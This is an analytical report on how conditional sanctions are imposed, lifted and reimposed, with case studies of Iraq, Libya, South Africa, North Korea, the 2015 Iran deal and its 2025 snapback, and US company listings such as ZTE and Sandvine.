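Iraq did not get relief from sanctions even though it had largely complied. Under Security Council Resolution 687 of April 1991, the ban on Iraqi exports was to end once the Council agreed that Iraq had disarmed. The United States could veto that agreement, and in 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright publicly rejected the view that sanctions should end once Iraq had met its weapons obligations.

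Saddam Hussein made Iraq's compliance impossible to prove. In 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed many of its weapons without inspectors present or good records. It then hid its biological weapons programme until 1995. Inspectors could compare what Iraq had bought or made with what they found, but they couldn't tell whether whatever was missing had been destroyed or hidden. They left in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, and returned only in November 2002. After the 2003 invasion, American-led investigators found no stockpiles beyond some old, abandoned chemical munitions.

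Sanctions on Iraq were a success by some measures but not by others. The country disarmed, and sanctions probably made it harder to rebuild its weapons programmes. But the government kept resisting despite heavy economic losses, and the sanctions ended only after its overthrow. Hufbauer and colleagues date the formal end to 22 May 2003, two months after the invasion began.

Libya initially received the sanctions relief it was promised. In 1999 the UN suspended sanctions imposed for the bombing of an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, after Libya handed over two suspects. Biersteker and van Bergeijk credit the promise of suspension with the breakthrough. In December 2003 Muammar Gaddafi announced that he would give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes, and American and British teams flew out nuclear equipment within weeks. The United States lifted its travel ban in February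 2004, allowed most trade in April, and ended its broader trade embargo in September. It removed Libya from its list of state sponsors of terrorism in 2006.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to sanctions. Libya opened secret weapons talks in March 2003, as the United States prepared to invade Iraq, and in October Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. By Pape's standard, the threat of force might explain the outcome just as well. The inspections also missed chemical weapons that Gaddafi had hidden, which the new government declared after his fall.

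NATO's 2011 air campaign helped overthrow Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, eight years after he had disarmed. Miller's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (CNAS, 2019) argues that this damaged the credibility of American promises. Within days of the first air strikes, North Korea's foreign ministry called Libya's disarmament a trick to weaken the country before attacking it. Libya had received sanctions relief on schedule, but Gaddafi's security assurances were informal and did not protect him from a later uprising and foreign intervention.

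South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up. President F. W. de Klerk ordered the programme closed soon after taking office in 1989, and engineers took apart six finished bombs. In July 1991 the country joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), agreeing not to have nuclear weapons and to allow inspections of its nuclear material. De Klerk did not reveal that the bombs had existed until March 1993.

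Sanctions were at most an indirect cause of South Africa's decision to give up its nuclear bombs. The main sanctions were meant to end apartheid, and the United States lifted most of its own in July 1991 because South Africa had met the political conditions for lifting them. Cuban troops were leaving neighbouring Angola and the Cold War was ending, so the bombs had lost much of their purpose. A government that wanted to rejoin the world economy had good reason to get rid of them even without a specific offer in return.

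The IAEA had to verify this disarmament after the fact. Its inspectors used the enrichment plant's operating records to estimate how much bomb-grade uranium it had made, and compared the result with the stock South Africa declared. After de Klerk's announcement, they also visited former weapons sites and interviewed staff. They found no sign that the country had kept a bomb. Like Iraq, South Africa had destroyed its weapons unobserved, but it gave inspectors wide access and had much less of a record of deceiving them. The audit worked because bombs need enriched uranium, and enrichment leaves physical evidence and plant records. South Africa also shredded its bomb designs, but inspectors could not be sure that every copy was gone.

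Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium production and let the IAEA monitor the freeze. In return, the United States promised fuel oil, two power reactors less suited to making bomb material, and a gradual easing of sanctions. North Korea didn't have to give a full account of its earlier plutonium production until work on the new reactors was well advanced. This let the freeze begin at once, but it left unresolved whether the country already had enough plutonium for a bomb.

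The United States and North Korea both fell short of their commitments under the 1994 Agreed Framework. Washington eased its main trade sanctions only in 2000, and builders poured the first concrete for the promised reactors in August 2002, although the target date for completing them was 2003. North Korea meanwhile began a secret uranium enrichment programme. According to CNAS, it did so after the United States had repeatedly delayed the promised benefits. American officials confronted North Korea about the programme in October 2002, fuel shipments stopped, and North Korea expelled the inspectors. The deal had still kept North Korea's plutonium programme frozen for eight years, which a simple count of successes and failures would miss.

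The Security Council imposed sanctions after North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006 and tightened them repeatedly until 2017. The 2019 Hanoi summit failed because North Korea offered to close its main nuclear complex in return for the lifting of most economic sanctions, and President Trump wanted more. China and Russia then shielded North Korea from further UN sanctions, as Davenport (2025) notes in the book review *Sanctions for Nuclear Disarmament and Non-Proliferation*. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN expert panel that reported on sanctions violations, and the panel closed at the end of April.

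Eleven governments, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up their own monitoring group later that year, but it has no UN mandate. By outside estimates, North Korea had dozens of warheads at the start of 2026, when the UN sanctions were still legally in force. Lifting them would require a Council vote, which any permanent member could block. A permanent member can therefore use its veto both to keep sanctions in place and to remove the people who report on compliance.

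### Where sanctions did best

A larger sample supports Drezner's expectation that allies concede more readily than adversaries. In Hufbauer and colleagues' data, senders succeeded in 46% of cases where earlier relations had been cordial and in 19% where they had been hostile. In seven of the nine successes against hostile targets, the sender also used or threatened military force. Biersteker and van Bergeijk find that sanctions also succeeded more often between close trading partners, with a success rate of almost 50% where trade with the sender exceeded 10% of the target's national product, compared with 33% overall.

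A newer study, *A Meta-Analysis of Determinants of Success and Failure of Economic Sanctions* (Demena and van Bergeijk, 2025), supports both patterns. It pooled 334 estimates from 37 studies and found that sanctions were more likely to succeed when the countries involved had traded heavily and had good relations beforehand, and when the sanctions were short. The trade finding depends on adjustments for differences between the studies, because the simple average of the trade estimates was slightly negative. Results conflicted even among papers in leading journals.

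About 40% of successful sanctions succeed in the first year, according to Biersteker and van Bergeijk. George Lopez, a contributor to the book Davenport reviews, thinks sanctions are most likely to change a state's behaviour within two and a half years. Targets do adapt over time by finding new suppliers or making goods themselves. But sanctions that work also tend to end, so short duration is partly a result of success, and a sender wouldn't improve its chances merely by giving up sooner.

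Researchers disagree more sharply about whether economic damage to the target helps sanctions succeed. Hufbauer and colleagues consider it one of the more reliable predictors of success. Pape found no statistically significant relationship between the two in his corrected data. Among the eight cases with the greatest losses, he counted one success and one unclear result, and those two targets had lost the least of the eight. Severe sanctions often target the most determined opponents, which would hide some of the effect of the damage.

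Narrow demands succeed more often than broad ones, and Sabatini and Isard (2025) report concern that competing goals and exaggerated language create expectations that sanctions cannot meet. Sanctions also work better when senders cooperate. In Morgan and colleagues' data, targets gave in to 51% of multilateral sanctions and 31% of unilateral ones. Wallensteen and Bekaj (2025), in *Preventing Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, conclude that sanctions alone rarely achieve their aims, and recommend adding inducements, inspections and an option to restore the penalties. One contributor to their edited book argues, for example, that a mixture of American pressure and incentives influenced West Germany's decision to join the NPT in 1969.

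The evidence behind these conditions is thin. In *Economic Sanctions and US Power*, Elliott warns that the cases are so different that they are hard to generalise from, and that the team's statistical models leave most of the variation in outcomes unexplained. Sanctions against nuclear programmes already under way succeeded most clearly in South Korea, Taiwan and Libya. South Korea and Taiwan relied on the United States for their defence, and Libya negotiated while American forces were invading Iraq.

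## How sanctions are lifted in stages and reimposed: Iran, 2015 to 2026

The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 is the most carefully designed use of conditional sanctions to date. Iran and the United States were long-standing enemies, and judging by earlier cases, sanctions seem least likely to work in that situation. But the sanctioning powers acted together, their demands were narrow, and both sides agreed in advance how relief would begin and how it could end. Iran negotiated the deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. The UN Security Council endorsed it in Resolution 2231 on 20 July 2015, six days after the negotiations ended.

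### What Iran had to limit

Bombs and most reactors depend on uranium-235, which makes up only about 0.7% of natural uranium. Centrifuges raise that share, typically to 3% to 5% for power reactors and about 90% for bombs. Most of the enrichment work comes early, so reactor fuel is closer to bomb material than it looks. Natural uranium has about 140 other uranium atoms for each atom of uranium-235. Uranium enriched to 3.67% has 26, and uranium enriched to 60% has fewer than one.

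A limit on the enrichment level therefore achieves little without limits on the stock of uranium and the number of centrifuges. Together, the three determine how long a country would need to make enough material for one bomb. American officials estimated that Iran would have needed two to three months before the deal and about a year under it.

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* (2015) reproduces the whole deal. These were its main limits and checks, with end dates counted from January 2016, when they took effect:

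| Limit or check | Terms | Duration | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enriching centrifuges | At most 5,060 of the oldest model, all at Natanz | 10 years | January 2026 |
| Enrichment level | At most 3.67% | 15 years | January 2031 |
| Stock of enriched uranium | Under 300 kilograms | 15 years | January 2031 |
| Fordow, an underground plant | No uranium enrichment and no nuclear material | 15 years | January 2031 |
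| Key centrifuge parts | IAEA surveillance | 20 years | January 2036 |
| Uranium ore concentrate | IAEA monitoring | 25 years | January 2041 |

Some of Iran's steps were easy to undo. It was allowed to store its surplus centrifuges under IAEA monitoring rather than destroy them. It could also keep testing small numbers of advanced centrifuges, which gave its engineers knowledge that inspectors could not take away. Other steps were close to permanent. Iran had to remove the core vessel of its Arak reactor, which could have produced plutonium for bombs, and fill the vessel's openings with concrete.

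### How the first relief began

The negotiators settled who would move first by tying the initial relief to a report from the inspectors. Iran had to act first, but those imposing the sanctions had already committed to the relief that would follow.

In late 2015 Iran removed thousands of centrifuges and shipped more than 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia. On 16 January 2016 the IAEA reported that Iran had completed the required steps. Under Resolution 2231, seven earlier Security Council resolutions on Iran ended when the Council received that report. No further vote was needed, so no member could hold out for more concessions. The EU and the United States eased their own sanctions the same day.

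The UN and the EU terminated most of their nuclear-related measures, while the United States promised only to "cease the application" of many of its own. Terminating a sanction removes it from the law, so the sender needs a new legal act to restore it, whereas a suspended sanction remains law but isn't applied. Congress had written many of the American sanctions into statutes that only it could repeal, so President Barack Obama suspended them with waivers, which he and his successor had to renew every few months. Obama also revoked several executive orders, but a later president could issue new ones just as easily.

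The deal put off permanent relief until both sides had built up a record:

- In October 2023, eight years after the deal took effect, the EU was to end its remaining nuclear-related sanctions and the US government was to seek repeal of the statutes. Iran was to seek ratification of the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access. All this could happen earlier if the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material in Iran was in peaceful use.
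- On 18 October 2025, Resolution 2231 itself was to expire, and the Council would stop treating Iran's nuclear programme as an open issue.

Suspension makes a sanction easier to restore, which strengthens the threat to reimpose it. It also makes relief worth less to the target, because the sender can withdraw that relief for reasons unrelated to compliance, as the United States did in 2018.

### The snapback clause

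Restoring UN sanctions would normally take a new resolution, which Russia or China could veto. Western governments therefore risked giving up the UN sanctions permanently in return for limits that Iran could later abandon. To prevent this, the negotiators agreed on a snapback clause under which the Security Council votes on whether to continue the relief, and a veto ends it.

The procedure has five steps:

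1. A participant in the deal takes its complaint to a Joint Commission of all the parties. The commission has 15 days to settle the matter, and foreign ministers can then have another 15. A three-member advisory board may give a non-binding opinion, which the commission has up to five days to consider.
2. If the complaint remains unresolved, that participant can notify the Security Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance". This starts a 30-day clock.
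3. Any Council member can then propose a resolution to continue the relief. If nobody does so within ten days, the Council's president must.
4. The Council votes, and any permanent member can veto the resolution.
5. If no such resolution has passed by the end of the thirtieth day, six of the old resolutions apply again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time. The relief survives only if the complaining state reports that the issue is resolved or the Council decides otherwise.

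The process takes about 65 days if nobody agrees to extend it. The restored UN sanctions do not apply retroactively to contracts that companies signed beforehand, as long as the deal allowed the work.

The clause solved the veto problem by letting one government end the sanctions relief for everyone. That government needs only to believe that a serious breach has occurred, and no court or inspector has to agree. If it is a permanent member of the Security Council, it can also veto the resolution that would keep the relief in place.

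The penalty also restores all six resolutions whether the breach is small or large, so senders have good reason to overlook small breaches. Iran had said on record that it would treat a snapback as grounds to stop complying. The senders could therefore use the snapback only once, and doing so would probably end the limits it was meant to enforce.

Iran had no equivalent protection. As a participant it could also file a complaint, but the automatic result would be sanctions on Iran. If a sender broke its promises, Iran's only real remedy was to stop meeting its own commitments.

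Finally, the clause was due to expire with Resolution 2231 in October 2025, more than five years before the limits on Iran's enrichment level and uranium stockpile were due to end. During those years, the countries imposing sanctions would have had no automatic UN penalty for a breach.

### Why banks stayed away

Iran's oil exports roughly doubled within a year of the relief, but its access to banks recovered much more slowly. In April 2016 the governor of its central bank, Valiollah Seif, complained that Iran had gained almost nothing from the deal.

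One reason was that the United States had lifted mainly its secondary sanctions, so Americans still could not do most business with Iran, with exceptions such as passenger aircraft, carpets and food. Dollar payments normally pass through banks in the United States, so a European bank that handled an Iranian payment in dollars could still break American law. Iran's Revolutionary Guards, a military force with large business interests, also remained under sanctions, and banks could not always tell which Iranian companies the Guards controlled.

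The potential fines were far larger than any likely profit. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay almost $9 billion for violating American sanctions on Sudan, Iran and Cuba. US Secretary of State John Kerry met European bankers in London in May 2016 to reassure them that legitimate business was allowed. HSBC's chief legal officer, Stuart Levey, who had previously run the US Treasury's campaign to persuade banks to leave Iran, replied in a newspaper article that HSBC had no intention of doing new business there.

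This caution was reasonable even though the relief was legally in force, because a bank deciding on a ten-year loan had to consider whether the next US president would keep renewing the waivers. The companies that did return had reason to regret it. The French oil company Total signed a contract in 2017 to develop an Iranian gas field and gave it up the following year, after the United States reimposed sanctions.

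### The American withdrawal and Iran's breaches

On 8 May 2018 President Trump announced that the United States would leave the deal and reimpose its sanctions, although the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was within the deal's limits. He objected that the limits would expire, that the deal left out Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups abroad, and that Iran had lied about its past weapons work. American sanctions returned in two stages, in August and November 2018. Congress did not have to vote because it had never repealed the sanctions statutes.

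Iran stayed within the main limits for another year while European governments looked for ways to preserve trade. It then broke them one at a time, announcing many of the steps in advance and offering to reverse them in return for relief:

- In July 2019 it exceeded the limits on its stock and enrichment level, and that November it resumed enrichment at Fordow.
- In January 2020 it dropped all remaining limits on enrichment.
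- In February 2021 it cut back inspections, and in April, after sabotage at Natanz, it began enriching to 60%.

Iran responded to American pressure by building up its stock of enriched uranium to put pressure on the United States in return. By May 2025 it had more than 400 kilograms enriched to 60%, according to the IAEA.

In 2020 the United States tried to trigger the snapback of UN sanctions under a deal it had left, after the Security Council refused to extend an arms embargo due to expire that October. In a letter published by the United Nations (2020), the US government argued that Resolution 2231 lists the United States among the participants, and that leaving a non-binding political arrangement could not change its rights under the resolution. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members disputed this, and the Council's president took no action. The United States declared the sanctions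 restored anyway, but almost no other country applied them. The episode showed that other governments would ignore an automatic procedure if they did not accept that the state that started it had the right to do so.

France, Germany and Britain, the three European parties, had taken their own complaint to the Joint Commission in January 2020 but did not notify the Council, because they still hoped to revive the deal and a snapback would have ended it. In October 2023, when permanent relief was due, the EU and Britain kept their remaining sanctions, citing Iran's breaches.

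On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's governing board found Iran in breach of its obligations to account for nuclear material. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and on 22 June the United States bombed Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and the last inspectors left in early July.

### The snapback of September 2025

The European governments had to notify the Council by mid-September or lose the snapback when it expired on 18 October. They offered to extend the deadline if Iran let inspectors return, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. They judged that Iran had not done enough, and notified the Council on 28 August.

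On 19 September the Council voted on a resolution to continue the relief. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted for it, nine members voted against and two abstained. It needed nine votes to pass, so it would have failed even without the vetoes that the clause was designed around. A week later the Council also rejected a Russian and Chinese draft that would have delayed the sanctions until 18 April 2026 to allow more time for diplomacy, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Security Council Resolution on Technical Extension of Resolution 2231* (2025). The old resolutions came back into force at midnight on 28 September.

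China and Russia rejected the result, arguing that the Europeans had not properly completed the deal's dispute procedure and had broken promises of their own. The clause leaves room for such an argument. According to a letter to the Council circulated by the United Nations (2025), the process starts when a participant refers the issue under the deal, and the parties disagreed over whether the European complaint of January 2020 still counted. In October, Iran, China and Russia declared that Resolution 2231 had expired on schedule, along with all its restrictions.

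The snapback therefore restored the sanctions in law, but not the coalition that had once enforced them. China buys most of Iran's exported oil, so its refusal to comply matters more to Iran's revenue than most other governments' compliance. The threat of snapback had not stopped Iran's breaches since 2019, and its use did not bring inspectors back to the bombed sites. Iran instead ended an inspection arrangement it had reached with the IAEA earlier in September. American sanctions had already been in place for seven years, so the UN measures could add only limited economic pressure. The case is therefore weak evidence of what a snapback could do to a country that was still receiving sanctions relief.

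### The June 2026 memorandum

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. A ceasefire followed in April, and on 17 June the American and Iranian presidents signed the Islamabad Memorandum of Understanding, a framework for reaching a final deal within 60 days, or longer if both sides agreed. The written version in News Central Asia's *Iran and USA sign MoU to end the war* (2026) has the same main terms on sanctions as the version a US official read to reporters, which Semafor printed in *Read the Iran deal, as told by the US*.

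| | 2015 deal | June 2026 memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Iran's first step | Cut its nuclear programme to fixed limits | Allow ships through the Strait of Hormuz; leave its nuclear programme as it was |
| The senders' first step | Lift nuclear-related sanctions after the IAEA's report | Start ending a naval blockade, allow oil sales and release frozen funds |
| Who judged compliance | The IAEA, on nuclear limits | A monitoring body that the two sides still had to set up |
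| How relief could end | Snapback for UN sanctions; each sender could also restore its own | The US Treasury could revoke its licences |

The memorandum deferred the hardest nuclear questions. Iran agreed that, at a minimum, it would down-blend its enriched uranium on site under IAEA supervision. Down-blending reverses enrichment by mixing the uranium with material that contains less uranium-235. But the two sides still had to agree on the method and schedule, and on whether Iran could enrich uranium in future. The United States promised to terminate all its sanctions only as part of the final deal. In the meantime, it would waive some sanctions but permanently end none, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026).

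Talks on these remaining points could start only once both sides had begun the first steps, including the oil waivers and the release of funds. This gave Iran early proof that relief was real, which it had lacked since 2018. It also required the United States to give up some of its leverage before Iran had handed over any uranium. A senior American official described the arrangement as a "dial" that would increase relief as Iran's behaviour improved, according to International Business Times' *US Releases 14-Point Memorandum of Understanding with Iran on Nuclear Issues*. But the memorandum did not specify how much relief each step would earn.

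The main early relief was a licence for Iranian oil, which OFAC's *Issuance of Iran-related General License* (2026) announced on 22 June and which was to run for only two months, until 21 August. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent linked it to free passage through the strait and access for the IAEA, according to The Express Tribune's *US authorizes Iranian oil sales amid talks on final peace deal* (2026). The licence went further than the 2016 relief in one respect. National Law Review's *OFAC Rescinds Iranian Sanctions Relaxation Following Renewed Conflict* (2026) explains that it allowed payments to Iran in dollars and even oil imports into the United States. This temporarily removed an obstacle that had kept banks away under the earlier deal.

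The licence lasted 16 days. In early July, projectiles hit several commercial ships in or near the strait. Kurdistan 24's *US Treasury Revokes License Allowing Iranian Oil Sales in Fresh Economic Pressure* (2026) reports that US officials blamed Iranian missiles for at least two of the strikes, which came after a one-week agreement to halt attacks expired. Iran had tied its cooperation in the strait to the release of $24 billion in frozen assets. OFAC's *Issuance of Amended Iran-related General License* (2026) revoked the oil licence on 7 July and gave buyers until 17 July to wind down their deals. The ceasefire collapsed the next day.

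A dispute over shipping ended relief meant to support nuclear talks. Critics of the 2015 deal had faulted it for covering only the nuclear programme. The memorandum also covered the war, the strait and reconstruction, so a breach in one area endangered the others.

On 24 August, eight days after the original negotiating period would have ended, the United States began a broader campaign called Operation Economic Outcast. It extended secondary sanctions to aviation, digital assets, gold, shipping and technology, and added nearly 60 people, companies and ships to its lists, according to National Law Review's *United States Reverses Course on Iran* (2026). The same day, OFAC's *Suspension of Certain Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations General Licenses* (2026) indefinitely suspended five older licences covering education abroad, personal money transfers, conferences, sport and academic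 exchanges.

In September OFAC suspended three more authorisations, all for aviation, and made denial the default for most new applications for individual licences. The Treasury also blocked a Turkish bank and moved to cut off the Emirati branches of Egypt's Banque Misr from the American financial system, according to Mondaq's *US Government Announces New Iran Sanctions Measures* (2026). Suspending the licences for students and families does not look like a conditional sanction, because OFAC's notice sets no condition that Iran could meet to have them restored.

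By November the two sides were deadlocked over who should commit first. The United States wanted written guarantees that Iran would eliminate its enriched uranium and not resume enrichment, according to Hindustan Times' *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock over enriched uranium stockpile, military escalation feared*. Iran was willing to discuss its uranium enriched to 60% but refused to send it abroad, and it would reopen the strait only if the United States met its conditions. Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi asked what use an agreement would be if the other side broke it two months later and the war resumed. President Trump said the US Navy had a blockade in the strait, according to Republic World's *‘Risk of Renewed Conflict’*. The two sides were still exchanging messages through Qatar and Pakistan.

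### What inspectors no longer know

Even if Iran agreed to give up its enriched uranium, inspectors would struggle to confirm that it had given up all of it. They normally keep a running account by starting from a measured stock, adding what the plants produce, subtracting what leaves, and comparing the result with what they find at the next visit. Cameras and seals cover the time between visits. If the record has a gap, inspectors cannot tell whether missing material is gone or hidden, as happened in Iraq.

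The IAEA lost this continuity of knowledge in two stages. Iran restricted access to surveillance data in February 2021 and removed many of the cameras in June 2022. The IAEA later concluded that it could no longer reconstruct how many centrifuges and centrifuge parts Iran had made. But inspectors still visited the enrichment plants and measured the uranium there.

Inspectors lost track of Iran's enriched uranium after the attacks of June 2025. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60% when the attacks began. By the agency's measure, about 42 kilograms at that level is enough for one bomb if Iran enriches it further, so the stock could supply roughly ten. Suppose Iran now presented 400 kilograms for down-blending and said the rest lay under rubble. The missing 41 kilograms would be almost enough for a bomb, and inspectors would have to search damaged tunnels or rely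 on Iran's word. In June 2026, Furlong reported in *Veterans Of Iran Talks Say Verifying Uranium Stocks* that former officials expected a "heavy slog" and thought it crucial how much access inspectors would get.

Military action therefore made any later deal harder to verify. The strikes damaged the enrichment plants and probably delayed Iran's programme, but the states imposing sanctions no longer have a reliable baseline for measuring Iran's compliance. Iran's decision to keep inspectors out contributed as much to this gap as the strikes did.

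### Did the deal fail, or did the United States break it?

Supporters of the 2015 deal argue that it worked until the United States left, and the timing supports them. The IAEA repeatedly found Iran within the main limits from January 2016 until a year after the American withdrawal. Iran began breaking the limits only after it had lost most of the economic benefit. The deal capped enrichment at 3.67% until 2031, but Iran reached 60% in 2021.

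Critics reply that Iran complied because the terms suited it. It could sell oil, keep its centrifuges in storage, study better ones and wait for the limits to expire. Obama acknowledged in 2015 that the time Iran needed to make material for a bomb could shrink almost to zero after about 13 years. In 2018 Israel revealed that it had seized an Iranian archive of earlier weapons work. Iran had kept the designs and records of a programme it denied having had, which made its intentions look less peaceful. On this view, the American withdrawal only brought forward a crisis that the deal had postponed.

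The evidence for the first argument is stronger because it comes from inspections that took place. The second is a prediction about what Iran would have done after 2026 or 2031, and the deal collapsed before anyone could test it. The deal's supporters can fairly say that a delay of 10 to 15 years was valuable in itself and left time to negotiate a further agreement. But critics were right about some of the flaws in the deal's design. The approaching expiry of the snapback clause forced the European governments to act in the middle of a crisis, and Iran's stored centrifuges and research helped it expand faster later.

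Longer limits would not have prevented the withdrawal. Obama never submitted the deal to the Senate as a treaty, and he had little chance of winning the required two-thirds majority there. Even a treaty might not have bound his successors, since American presidents withdrew from arms control treaties with Russia in 2002 and 2019. Stronger protection would have required giving the United States more to lose by withdrawing, such as large American investments in Iran, but the remaining American sanctions mostly prohibited those.

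## How restrictions on companies are imposed and removed

A sanctioned company can apply for relief directly to the office that listed it, without a rival government having to sign a deal. The company may be able to fix the problem by dropping a customer or replacing its directors. But the tests for relief are demanding, and for Chinese technology companies, the penalty can also depend on trade talks between Washington and Beijing.

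### Getting on and off the Entity List

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes the Entity List, but a committee decides which names go on it. Commerce chairs the committee, whose other members come from State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury. Any member can propose a name, and the committee must vote within 30 days unless all members agree to wait. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, the committee can add a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one.

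Whether removal requires a majority or a unanimous vote matters a great deal to a company deciding whether to reform. Suppose five departments vote, and each independently has an 80% chance of being satisfied with the company's changes. A majority would approve removal about 94% of the time, but all five would agree only about 33% of the time. Real departments consult one another, so their votes aren't independent. A department that loses the vote can take the matter to two more senior bodies and then to the president. The company can't appeal within BIS, and a 2018 law exempts the decision from most of the usual court review.

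According to BIS's *§ 744.11 License requirements that apply to entities*, the committee may remove a company from the list that has stopped the conduct that got it listed and is unlikely to resume it, or that no longer poses a significant risk. But a company can also be listed for reasons outside its control, such as its government's refusal to let American officials check where exported goods went, and reforming the company would not fix that.

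The list already includes AI developers. In March 2025 Commerce added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which it accused of developing AI models and chips for military use, according to Tom's Hardware's *US expands China trade blacklist, closes subsidiary loopholes*. The stated offence was helping China's military, so the academy could not have avoided the listing just by keeping its models below a capability threshold.

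### Getting off the Treasury's list

OFAC, which runs the Treasury's list, doesn't need a committee's unanimous agreement. But to be removed, a company listed on several legal grounds has to show for each one that the listing had no basis or that circumstances have changed. OFAC also warns companies to consult it before they sell assets to distance themselves from a sanctioned party, because the sale could itself lead to new sanctions.

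In June 2026 OFAC opened an online portal for petitions for removal from its sanctions lists, where listed parties can also request a "courtesy document" listing unclassified sources behind the decision (OFAC, 2026). The document helps only if the important evidence is unclassified. Morgan Lewis' *OFAC Launches Online Reconsideration Portal for Seeking Removal from Sanctions Lists* (2026) advises companies listed on the basis of classified intelligence to focus on what has changed since they were listed, because they can't rebut evidence they haven't seen. The firm also expects some reviews to remain slow, since OFAC may need to consult other agencies.

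| | Entity List | Treasury list |
|---|---|---|
| Main effect | Suppliers need a licence, which BIS will probably refuse | Assets are frozen, and Americans may not do business with the company |
| Who decides on removal | A committee of four or five departments, unanimously | OFAC, sometimes after consulting other agencies |
| What the company must show | It has stopped and is unlikely to resume, or no longer poses a significant risk | The listing had no basis, or circumstances have changed |
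| After a refusal | No appeal within BIS | A new petition with new evidence or arguments, or a lawsuit |

The Russian energy and metals group EN+ shows how much change the Treasury may demand before it lifts sanctions. OFAC listed the company in April 2018 because the sanctioned businessman Oleg Deripaska controlled it. OFAC removed it in January 2019, after Deripaska cut his stake from about 70% to below 45%, independent directors took a majority of the board seats, and the company accepted continuing audits. Deripaska himself stayed on the list. Global Sanctions' *US De-listing* cites the removal as an example of relief in return for restructuring and governance changes. Restructuring worked because the objection was to the company's owner, and outsiders could check who held the shares.

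### ZTE and the suspended penalty

ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, won relief in 2018 under terms that come closer to a complete conditional sanction than either list does. In 2017 it admitted illegally shipping American equipment to Iran and agreed to pay $892 million. The Commerce Department then removed it from the Entity List and suspended a seven-year denial order, a harsher measure than a listing because it bans supplies outright.

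In April 2018 Commerce activated the order because ZTE had lied about its reforms. It had claimed to have reprimanded dozens of employees involved in the scheme or cut their bonuses, but had done neither. ZTE depended on American chips and software, and it stopped its main operations within four weeks.

Under a new settlement that June, ZTE had to:

- pay $1 billion and put another $400 million in escrow, an account held by a third party, which it would lose if it broke the rules again;
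- replace its board and senior managers within 30 days;
- pay for a team of outside compliance monitors, chosen by BIS and reporting to it, for ten years; and
- accept a new denial order, which BIS suspended for ten years but could activate after a breach.

BIS lifted the ban on 13 July, once ZTE had deposited the escrow money.

The suspended denial order works like a snapback for companies, and in some ways works better. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can restore the penalty without foreign governments having to accept its decision. BIS can also use the escrow money to impose a smaller punishment for a smaller breach, an option the Iran snapback lacked.

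ZTE's relief depended on more than good conduct. In May 2018 President Trump announced that he and China's president, Xi Jinping, were working to get the company back into business, and he linked its case to wider trade talks. The Senate passed a defence bill that would have restored the ban, but Congress dropped the provision from the final law. In 2022 a federal judge found that ZTE had violated the separate probation from its criminal case through visa fraud, but imposed no further penalty. Other companies could conclude that they would survive a breach if their government had something to offer in return.

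The case was also easy in that sales to Iran were a small part of ZTE's business, while losing American parts threatened all of it. An AI developer told to give up its best model might lose most of its expected profits, so the same penalty would have to outweigh a much larger loss.

### Sandvine and the spyware makers

The Canadian company Sandvine sold equipment that telecoms operators use to inspect and manage internet traffic. It can also block websites or redirect a person's phone to a page that installs spyware. In 2023 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found that someone had used a Sandvine device to redirect an Egyptian presidential candidate's phone to such a page. Commerce listed the company in February 2024 over web monitoring, censorship and the targeting of activists and dissidents.

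Sandvine responded by withdrawing from countries where it did business. By September 2024, it said it had left 32 and was leaving another 24, including Egypt. It also added human rights experts to its leadership and pledged 1% of its profits to protecting internet freedom. Commerce took Sandvine off the list in October, eight months after adding it, because the company had taken steps "to address the misuse of its technology", according to Khaleej Times' *US imposes curbs on firms over support of Pakistan, Iran weapons programmes*. California Insider reported that on the same day BIS removed Hefei Bitland, a Chinese computer maker that had ceased to exist.

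Sandvine won relief partly by promising to finish leaving the countries on its list. The promise was fairly easy to check because telecoms operators know whose equipment they run and researchers can sometimes detect it from outside. Sandvine could also give up the objectionable customers and stay in business, because operators in democracies use the same equipment for ordinary traffic management.

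NSO Group, an Israeli company, has a harder task because its product, Pegasus, is spyware that can take over a phone and read its messages. NSO sells Pegasus to governments. Commerce listed the company in November 2021, saying that foreign governments had used its tools against journalists, activists and officials. NSO has since lobbied to be taken off the list. American investors bought it in 2025, and David Friedman, a former US ambassador to Israel, became its executive chairman.

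NSO was still on the list in January 2026, when it published a transparency report and promised greater accountability. The report did not include figures for customers that NSO had rejected or cut off over human rights abuses. Without such figures, or access for an outside monitor, the committee has little way to tell whether the company's conduct has changed along with its management. NSO's customers are mostly intelligence and police agencies that want their purchases kept secret, which makes the evidence harder to produce even if the company has reformed.

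Intellexa, a group of companies behind the rival spyware Predator, faces both kinds of restriction. Commerce listed four of the group's companies in July 2023. The Treasury froze the assets of Intellexa's founder, Tal Dilian, and several associates and companies in March 2024, and added more names that September. Predator activity fell after the first Treasury sanctions, but within months the security company Recorded Future reported new infrastructure for the spyware. The sanctions seem to have disrupted the business without ending it.

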